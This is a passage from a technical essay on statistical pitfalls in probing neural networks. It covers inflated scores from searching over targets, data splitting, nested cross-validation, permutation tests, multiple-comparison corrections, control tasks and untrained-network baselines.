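Some families can't be counted. In chess, a researcher might define a player's material as a weighted sum of the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops and so on, and let the weights vary until a linear probe does well. More generally, the target is

y = β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β_q f_q,

where the f's are q chosen features of the input and the β's are free. Finding the probe weights and the β's that together give the highest R² is a standard statistical problem, called canonical correlation analysis. Its theory says how high R² will go when activations and features are completely unrelated.

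For p activation dimensions, q features and n independent samples of normally distributed data, the largest in-sample R² (the one calculated on the data used for fitting) is approximately

( √[ (p/n)(1 − q/n) ] + √[ (q/n)(1 − p/n) ] )².

The formula gives the upper edge of the range in which the squared correlations fall. The largest squared correlation lies close to that edge when p, q and n are all large and n exceeds p + q. If q is tiny compared with n, the formula reduces to p/n, which is roughly the expected in-sample R² for a single fixed target. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) reviews this result from random matrix theory and credits the first proof to *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008).

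| Samples | One fixed target, 512 dimensions | Best combination of 20 features, 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

At 5,000 samples, a probe for a fixed but useless target has an R² of 0.10, and adjusting the target's twenty coefficients raises it to 0.14. Most of the inflation comes from fitting the probe's 512 weights and would occur without any search over targets. Bykhovskaya and Gorin caution that, in high dimensions, squared correlations well above zero don't imply that two datasets are related.

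All of this excess disappears on fresh data. Once the weights and the β's are fixed, the predictions have no systematic relation to the target on new samples. Their variation only adds error, so the average R² falls below zero. This requires that the fresh data played no part in choosing the weights or the β's. Modell searched in this way for the best function of a place's coordinates, so it matters that the R² came from held-out places.

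### When a large dataset is smaller than it looks

Interpretability researchers can often generate as many inputs as they like. With 100,000 independent items, the best of 960 useless targets gains half a point by luck, and a search over twenty adjustable coefficients gains less than 0.01 in R². In large probing datasets, luck is therefore a smaller threat than two problems that come from counting items as independent when they aren't.

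Suppose that the 100,000 items are words, taken from 1,000 documents with 100 words each. If a probe gets one word in a document right, it may be more likely to get the others right too, because they share a topic and a style. Let ρ be the correlation between the probe's errors on two words from the same document. For groups of k items, n items are then worth only about

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 words are worth about 9,200, and the expected gain of the best of 960 useless targets rises from 0.5 to 1.7 points. With ρ = 1 they are worth 1,000, and the gain is back to five points. Positions from one game of Othello raise the same problem, since most of the board stays unchanged from one move to the next. The canonical correlation formula depends on independence as well, and according to Bykhovskaya and Gorin the assumption can be relaxed only slightly.

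A search can inflate the best score even more when the target has one value per group. For example, 100,000 sentences about 50 cities provide only 50 labels if the target is each city's climate or population. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on 512 dimensions can realise any labeling of 50 points in general position. If sentences about the same city have similar activations, a probe could therefore learn labels assigned by coin flips and score close to 100% on held-out sentences about the same cities, because those sentences carry the same labels. Exposing the problem requires testing on new cities, which are scarce. If the test set contains 50 new cities, and the probe is right or wrong about all the sentences on a city together, the standard deviation of its accuracy is seven percentage points. The best of twenty useless targets is then expected to reach 63%.

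### Dead salmon

A probe can also beat chance on plenty of independent data when training has taught the network nothing. The best-known warning about this is named after a brain-scanning experiment. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Then they tested every voxel for a difference between the photograph periods and the rest periods, with a threshold of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance would produce about eight at that threshold. After the researchers corrected for multiple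 comparisons, no voxel passed, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

The salmon study's point was that many published studies skipped this correction. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected. They also noted that correction doesn't fix the error of selecting voxels for their high correlation with something and then reporting that correlation. The reported correlation is inflated for the same reason as the best score in a search over targets. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, complain that people keep citing the salmon as proof that functional MRI is unreliable, when the study was meant to show that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. The original data are lost, but they scanned another dead fish and got the same result.

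*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, in place of the salmon. Every weight in the model was set at random. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they correlated the principal components of the activations, the directions along which these vary most, with whether the review was positive or negative. Several components had p-values below 5%. A simple probe on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

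The paper calls this the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons removes it. In the harder cases, the score is far above chance but no higher than a random network's. With 1,000 sentences, sentiment probes scored well above chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish their scores at any layer from those of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Part-of-speech probes beat the probes on the random copies only in the middle layers.

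A random network can do this because its activations still depend on the input words. A review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn to use the difference. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test contain no information about parts of speech. A linear probe can already read much of that information from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words or word fragments at the input, and it persists through random layers.

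An experiment on geography separates the two sources. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. With trained layers, R² stayed slightly above this random baseline, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Training therefore added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A search over targets makes this worse because it selects whatever is easiest to predict. The usual safeguard is to run the same probes on an untrained network.

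*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds. The right-hand column applies them to searches over targets.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example in a search over targets |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or lacks a correction for multiple comparisons | A useless target wins by luck |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation allowed fits poorly | The family contains only absolute colours, and linear probes stop at about 75% |
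| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | All seven Othello targets succeed |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A researcher takes a high score for sentiment as proof that the network computes sentiment, when the words alone would give it |

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. According to the paper, ordinary statistical practice deals with the estimation error, and comparison with randomised networks deals with much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem, partly because a larger and more complex set of hypotheses is more likely to contain a spurious one that happens to fit. More data reduces the estimation error but not the mismatch or the non-identifiability.

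## Splitting the data and correcting for the search

A score that is partly due to luck tends to fall on fresh data, so the simplest way to correct for a search is to hold some data out of it. The procedure uses three sets of data.

1. Before training any probe, divide the data at random into a training set, a selection set and a test set, and save the division.
2. On the training set, fit a probe for every candidate target, at every layer and with every setting that the search covers.
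3. Score all these probes on the selection set, and use the scores to choose the target, the layer and the settings.
4. Write down the choice, its strongest rival and the margin by which it must win.
5. Open the test set once, score the winner and the rival on it, and report both scores whatever they turn out to be.

The selected target's test score is unbiased because the test data did not influence the selection. If a researcher revises the target after a disappointing test score, the revised target needs a new test set.

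To plan the size of an experiment, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1. The average over n independent units lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the score to within two percentage points with 95% probability takes about 4,600 units. This bound holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who watches the score as data come in and stops when it looks good needs a margin that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. At 10,000 units, the simplest such margin in Asiaee's paper is 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 points when n is fixed in advance.

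### Splitting by independent unit

If two examples share a label or most of their content, they belong in the same set. A random split by token or by position usually breaks this rule.

| Data | Unit to keep together | What a finer split would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Board positions | The game | Nearly identical boards from consecutive moves |
| Sentences about cities | The city | The city's label |
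| Words in documents | The document | Topic and style |
| Prompts containing a number | The number | The number's value |

Some datasets are hard to split cleanly. Othello has only 244 legal sequences of four opening moves, so early positions recur in all three sets even after a split by game. It helps to report accuracy separately for test positions that don't occur in the training set. In a dataset of sums such as 37 + 58, each number appears in many prompts, so the researcher can split the numbers first and discard every prompt that mixes numbers from different sets. Assigning 60% of the numbers to training and 20% to each of the other sets keeps about 44% of the prompts.

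Splitting can't remove a confound that all the sets share. Suppose large cities appear more often in text, and activations vary with how often a name appeared in the network's training data. A probe for population could then succeed by using name frequency, and it would succeed equally well on the training, selection and test sets. A baseline that uses frequency alone could expose this, as could testing on cities for which frequency and population are not correlated. Splitting doesn't expose an empty claim either, which can only be ruled out by restricting the family of candidate targets.

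### Nested cross-validation for small data

With 50 cities, a test set might contain ten, and the accuracy of guessing on ten cities has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of a small number of cities. Five-fold cross-validation divides the cities into five groups, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each group has been held out once. But a researcher who picks the target with the best cross-validated score and then reports that score has again used the same data to choose the target and to test it.

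Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used simulated gene data to measure how much tuning a classifier's settings by cross-validation biases the error estimate. Each dataset had 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so the true error rate was 50%. The cross-validated error of the winning settings averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

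Their remedy, nested cross-validation, puts the complete search inside another loop. For the 50 cities, it works as follows:

1. Set aside ten cities.
2. On the other 40, run the whole search, using five-fold cross-validation within those 40 to choose a target.
3. Fit a probe for the chosen target on all 40, and score it on the ten.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups of ten set aside, and average the five scores.

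With twenty candidates, this takes about 500 small regressions. In the simulation, the nested estimate averaged 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic because each classifier was trained on one fewer sample. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

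The averaged score evaluates the search rather than any single target, because the five rounds may choose different targets. If three rounds choose population and two choose its logarithm, the report should include those counts.

Cross-validated scores also vary more than textbook formulas predict. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that a probe trained on the other examples' labels scores each held-out example, so scores and labels are not independent even when there is no signal to find. The paper therefore tests its probes against a standard deviation 1.4 times the textbook value.

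### A permutation test for the whole search

Simulation can replace such formulas. Make a table with one row per unit and one column per candidate target, and then:

1. Run the complete search on the real data and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the rows among the units, leaving the activations where they are. Each unit receives another unit's entire row, which preserves the correlations between candidates.
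3. Rerun the complete search and record its best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled searches.
5. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled searches that scored at least as well as the real one) / (999 + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this formula for its comparisons with randomised networks. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of reruns. The number of reruns only limits how small p can get. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 reruns and 0.001 with 999.

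Each shuffled search selects its own best candidate, so the test accounts for the number of candidates and their correlations. It can't account for definitions the researcher would have invented after seeing different data, because nobody can rerun that step. For linear regression, the test takes a modest amount of compute, since the activations never change and the most computationally intensive step is done only once.

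Shuffling by game needs one adjustment. If each game receives another game's targets, move by move, "whose turn it is" hardly changes, because it depends almost entirely on the move number. A probe for it would score close to 100% in every shuffled search, and no real result could beat that. Subtracting each candidate's average shuffled score from both its real and shuffled scores before picking the best solves this.

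The null hypothesis of this test is that the activations have no association with any of the candidates. It is false for almost every network, because the activations and the targets both depend on the input. With enough data, it can be rejected even for a network with random weights, as the sentiment probes on random copies of BERT showed. A p-value of 0.001 therefore means only that a probe can predict at least one candidate somewhat better than chance. This is useful to know with 50 cities, but of very little use with 100,000 games. The test is also good for finding leaks. If someone splits sentences about cities at random, even the shuffled searches will score far above chance.

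### Comparing the top two candidates

Usually the question is whether one definition beats another. A paired bootstrap on the test set answers it:

1. For each unit, compute the winner's score minus the rival's.
2. Draw as many units as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval for the true difference.

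Pairing matters because some items are hard for both probes. Suppose that two probes are 90% and 88% accurate on the same 1,000 independent items. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be luck. But if there are only 40 items that just one probe gets right, 30 for the first probe and 10 for the second, the standard error of the paired difference is 0.63 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

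This simple version works because the two candidates were already chosen on the selection set. Without a separate test set, each resample has to repeat the choice as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for random seeds, using a bootstrap that compares types of probe after keeping the best of 100 seeds for each.

### Correcting a list of p-values

Sometimes a researcher has a p-value for each of many candidates and wants to say which ones a network encodes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, m. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm's version gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

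The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. Its standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. The thresholds for seven invented p-values are as follows.

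| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Accepted | | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Bonferroni or Holm suits a claim about one particular target, which a single false positive would ruin, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a shortlist for further experiments, where a few false positives do little harm. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports uncorrected p-values alongside Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections. Seven of its sixteen main tests were significant before correction and six after Holm's. The test that lost significance was a negative control,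 where the effect was not supposed to appear.

Permutation tests need many more shuffles under a Bonferroni correction. With 960 tests, the threshold is about 0.00005, but 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001. Each test would need at least 19,199 shuffles to reach the threshold. The whole-search test avoids this because it produces a single p-value.

### Returning to the same data

These corrections need a complete list of tests, which a search that keeps returning to its selection set doesn't have. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who reuses the holdout set. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes, and the labels were coin flips. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a threshold,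 then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. Cross-validation or the bootstrap would not have prevented this. Adding exceptions to a target's definition one by one carries the same risk.

Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout set. For each question, such as "how accurate is this probe?", it compares the answers on the training and holdout sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more answers. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting,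 and in a second simulation with some real correlations, the analyst still found a good classifier.

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of this work, notes that the obvious alternative, a fresh sample for every question, needs data in proportion to the number of questions. Thresholdout's requirement grows much more slowly but starts very high. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, and answers within five points with 95% probability, its theorem requires about 55 million independent holdout examples. By the bound that Asiaee uses, 100 fresh test sets would need about 166,000 in total. With these settings, Thresholdout needs less data only beyond roughly 30,000 questions. In practice it may work with far less data than the theorem requires, as it did in the simulations, but then the guarantee no longer applies. A researcher who can generate more games is better off generating a new test set.

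### Recording the search

All of these methods depend on knowing which targets the researchers tried, and published work seldom reports this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, proposes six standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes and stability across random seeds and data splits. None covers how many targets the researchers tried.

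At a minimum, the researcher turns the dated list of candidates into a log by adding the data used and the score for each definition, including those abandoned after a quick look. A stronger safeguard is preregistration, in which the researcher publishes the hypotheses and planned analysis, with a date, before seeing the data that will test them. In a search over targets, the natural time to preregister is step 4 of the three-way split, when the choice of target is final and the test set is still closed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is an example from interpretability. It adds the outcomes beneath the registered decision rules without editing the rules, and lists the analyses that were not preregistered.

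Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template that also asks for the history of pilot tests, including how many versions of a prompt the researcher tried. Vaccaro worries that trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so a long search leaves no trace. Probing has the same problem. As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 defensible ways, and the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

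A specification curve plots the outcomes of all the analyses in order of size and marks below each one the choices that produced it. For a search over targets, each point would be one definition at one layer, and a reader could see whether the best result is well ahead of the rest or only slightly better than many others.

### How far defensible choices move a result

The most thorough evidence on this in interpretability concerns circuits, not probes. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to account for some behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to identify the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the way of disabling components and the measure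 of success, and took every option from published code. Mahale preregistered the plan and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

The grid contained 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and its location in the network. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers (41.1% of analyses), and the second most common placed it in the late layers (28.5%). The typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

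| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| Way of disabling components | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Fixing the seed made almost no difference, so checks across seeds alone could miss most of this disagreement. Mahale computed no p-values across the grid because its cells were chosen by design and are not an independent sample. The percentages also depend on what the grid contains, because one of the four measures of success supplied 52% of the surviving circuits. The study covers only one model and one task. At a fixed size, the circuits disagreed less often than random ones (27.5% against 42.3%), so they did carry information.

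In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) reran the same circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples for each of three tasks and three language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For the same task and model, the overlap averaged 0.561 across bootstrap samples and 0.790 across newly generated datasets. The bootstrap is a harsher test because each sample omits about 37% of the original examples. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under the bootstrap exceeds 0.8.

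Different circuits may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. Mahale tested this explanation for the GPT-2 circuits and rejected it, because whether one circuit got an example right barely predicted whether another would. The two studies used different tasks and varied different things, so both may be correct.

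The same check takes little compute for a search over targets. It involves rerunning the search on 100 bootstrap samples of units and counting how often each definition wins. If the wins are divided, the next step is to see how similar the winners are. For numbers between 100 and 200, the logarithm and the square root have a correlation of about 0.999, so a split between them means that the two targets are too similar to tell apart with the data. A split between black/white and mine/yours would mean that the search had not determined which of two different targets is better.

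## Choosing baselines: control tasks, untrained networks and input-only floors

Even a trustworthy test score for the winning target has to be compared with baselines. A probe can beat guessing because it has memorised labels, because any network with the same architecture would have passed the information along, or because the answer is easy to work out from the input. Each explanation needs its own baseline.

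### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 categories. They then built a control task that assigns the same categories to words at random. Each distinct word (word type) gets one label, drawn in the proportions in which the real labels occur, and keeps it in every sentence. If "run" is assigned "adjective", it counts as an adjective throughout the training and test text.

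Fixing one label per word makes the task learnable. If every occurrence drew its own label, no probe could beat chance on held-out text, however much it had memorised. With one label per word, a probe that can recognise a word from its activation and has memorised the word's label will also be right on held-out text, except for words that never occurred in training. The network can't have learned the labels, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. They define

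selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. Because the answer is a position in the sentence, they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. It scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations.

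| Task | Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

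On parts of speech, the multilayer probes were 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but more than 21 points less selective. Their small advantage in accuracy could easily come from a greater capacity to memorise. On dependencies, they were clearly more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did little to make the multilayer probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising the one-layer probe's selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Even the linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary labels right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

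For numerical targets, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the values among cities or countries and compared errors:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

Each city appeared in either the training data or the test data, so memorising values didn't help on the test data, and the control probe could at best predict the mean. If it does predict the mean and the errors are squared, the formula equals R². But a control probe that overfits does worse than the mean, which makes the real probe look better. This happened when linear probes were used to predict the populations of countries. GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models but also the best error reduction, because its control error was so high.

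### Activations help with the control task too

Hewitt and Liang's reasoning assumes that only the probe can solve a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe got 48.8% of the arbitrary labels right on the trained network and 35.8% on the random one. A multilayer probe got 69.6% and 45.7%. The score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, probably because training makes it easier to tell from an activation which word produced it.

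They also tried a method without a separate probe, which trains a prefix of artificial words, places it before the sentence, and reads the answer from the network's next-word prediction. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. Judged by the random network, however, it learned the least on its own. It reached only 13.1% on the real task there, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%.

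Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. It is still useful for comparing probes of the same kind on the same activations, but a difference in selectivity between two networks may mean only that words are easier to identify from one network's activations.

### Giving the control task the same freedom as the search

Even for a single network, selectivity guards against a flexible probe, not against a flexible choice of target. Suppose that a search covers twenty two-way targets with similar proportions, and write A_j for the accuracy on target j. The random labels ignore what a target means, so the control accuracy C is about the same for all twenty. The winner's selectivity is

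max(A_j − C) = max(A_j) − C.

The same target wins as before, and anything that inflated its accuracy inflates its selectivity by the same amount.

The obvious adaptation is to search over arbitrary targets as well, and to compare the best real target with the best arbitrary one. This is a proposal, not an established method. It would work as follows:

1. List everything that gave the real search its freedom: the number of candidates, their categories and proportions, the relations between them, and any coefficients or exceptions that the researcher could adjust.
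2. Build a control family with the same freedom. If each candidate assigns a label to every word, shuffle whole rows of labels among the words, as in the permutation test for a whole search.
3. Run the complete search on the control family, including the choice of layer and settings, and score its winner on the test set.
4. Repeat this with 99 control families, and compare the real winner with the 99 control winners.

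Unlike in that test, the same words occur in both the training and test text, as they do in almost any running text, so memorised labels help. If each word appeared in only one of the two sets, the two tests would be the same.

Suppose two researchers look for a linear encoding of how formal a word is. Researcher A tries twenty fixed definitions of formality. Researcher B tries twenty others, the best of which reaches only 74% accuracy. B then adds exceptions, covering up to 15% of the text, for individual words that the probe gets wrong.

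| Invented results | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Best real target | 86% | 88% |
| One ordinary control task | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary selectivity | 16 points | 18 points |
| Best control target, average over 99 families | 73% | 87% |
| Best real minus best control | 13 points | 1 point |
| Control families that match or beat the real one | 0 of 99 | 30 of 99 |

Ordinary selectivity favours B, but comparing best with best favours A, because exceptions help arbitrary labels almost as much as they help B's definitions. The permutation-test p-values are 0.01 for A and 0.31 for B. The whole range of control results is worth reporting, not just the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that a random-label control and a random-direction control differed more in their spread than in their means.

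For targets built from a few variables, a researcher can create controls by shuffling the variables' joint states. The seven Othello targets are products of three two-valued variables, which have eight joint states. Shuffling these states turns the seven products into seven even splits with the same relations among them. This can produce only 30 families of targets, including the real one. Eight of them share no target with the real family, so a researcher could run all eight as controls.

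We can calculate the possible scores if the eight states are equally common and there is no noise. Each of the eight control families contains four targets that agree with mine/yours on six of the eight states, after swapping labels where necessary. If the network linearly encodes only mine/yours, or only mine/yours and the turn, the best control target therefore scores 75% and the best real target scores 100%. If the eight average activations are in general position, every real and control target scores 100%.

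Control families may be too easy to beat. Sensible targets usually give similar inputs similar labels, and random labelings don't. A network tends to give similar inputs similar activations even before training, so a sensible target can beat every random labeling without the network having learned anything about that target.

### Untrained networks

Probing an untrained copy of the network addresses this problem, because it shows how much a probe can read before any training.

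In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), testing an untrained network revealed a problem that the shuffled-label control did not. Probes for number comparisons scored between 0.86 and 0.89 at training step 0, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. The paper attributes the high scores to its cross-validation, which kept each pair of numbers within one fold but let individual numbers recur across folds. A probe could therefore learn a value for each number and use those values to compare new pairs, even if the network had computed no comparison.

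Hewitt and Liang found the opposite case. Their untrained baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through a layer with random weights. Linear probes for parts of speech were almost as accurate on this baseline (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but their selectivity was much lower (20.6 against 31.4). Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing. From the difference in selectivity, Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words and more on something the network had learned. This is plausible but not conclusive, since the lower control accuracy directly shows only that words were harder to identify in the trained layer.

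What the baseline measures depends on which weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options, including randomising all the weights or a single block of layers and using a partly trained network, and recommends reporting which was used. Randomising everything also removes what the word vectors learned, so the gap between the trained network and the baseline includes their contribution. Keeping the trained word vectors isolates what the later layers add. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) strengthens its baseline by training the word vectors and the output layer on the task while the layers between them stay random. Another option on the list, a random rotation of the activations, doesn't work as a baseline for ordinary linear probes, because the probe's weights can rotate to match and give the same score.

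The probe on the untrained network should also be tuned as carefully as the probe on the trained one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed the image model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in generated scenes. The trained network had an average R² of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. Both probes used the same penalty on large weights, which penalised the untrained network more because its activations varied less. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66. A search over targets should likewise select the target, layer and settings separately for the baseline. Comparing the best of 960 combinations on the trained network with one fixed combination on the untrained network would again inflate the difference between them.

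A linear probe on a wide enough untrained network will match one on the trained network for almost any smooth target. Kutluozen and colleagues derive this from the theory of random features, which says that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate any smooth enough function. In their simulation, the inputs depended on two hidden numbers, and a linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from a random network with about 100 units. With DINOv3's 768 dimensions, a clear gap remained between the trained and untrained networks for the positions of the animals.

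A network can learn something useful in training even if a probe scores about the same on it as on an untrained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds candidate drug molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained one. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what the network learned.

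Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the variance in the activations the target explains. For DINOv3, a linear function of the twelve positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained network and 2% in the untrained one. That is a ratio of about ten, compared with about 1.4 for ordinary probes with tuned penalties. A low percentage doesn't rule out a faithful encoding, because a network may store a variable in directions with little variance.

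### Controls for position

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can sometimes build a control around it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for chain of thought, the text a language model writes when it reasons step by step. They copied the activation at each position in the chain into a second run, where the prompt asked only for the answer. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

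Activations early in the chain recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could simply detect the position and predict its usual success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two control probes for each real one. The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, so a probe can solve it only by identifying positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels.

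They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the average scores over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Predicting from success rates by position thus scores only three to five points above guessing, and the real probes score 26 to 28 points higher than that. The controls also help identify failures. On a causal judgment task, the probe for Qwen scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar design on a bracket-matching task, swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs. Control accuracy stayed at about 24%, the level position alone would give, while real probes reached 100%.

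These controls exclude only the shortcut they were built for. If activations recorded just after a digit recovered the answer more often, a probe could use this pattern and still beat both of Mehrafarin and Konstas's controls. Ruling that out requires measuring how well the tokens alone predict the label.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

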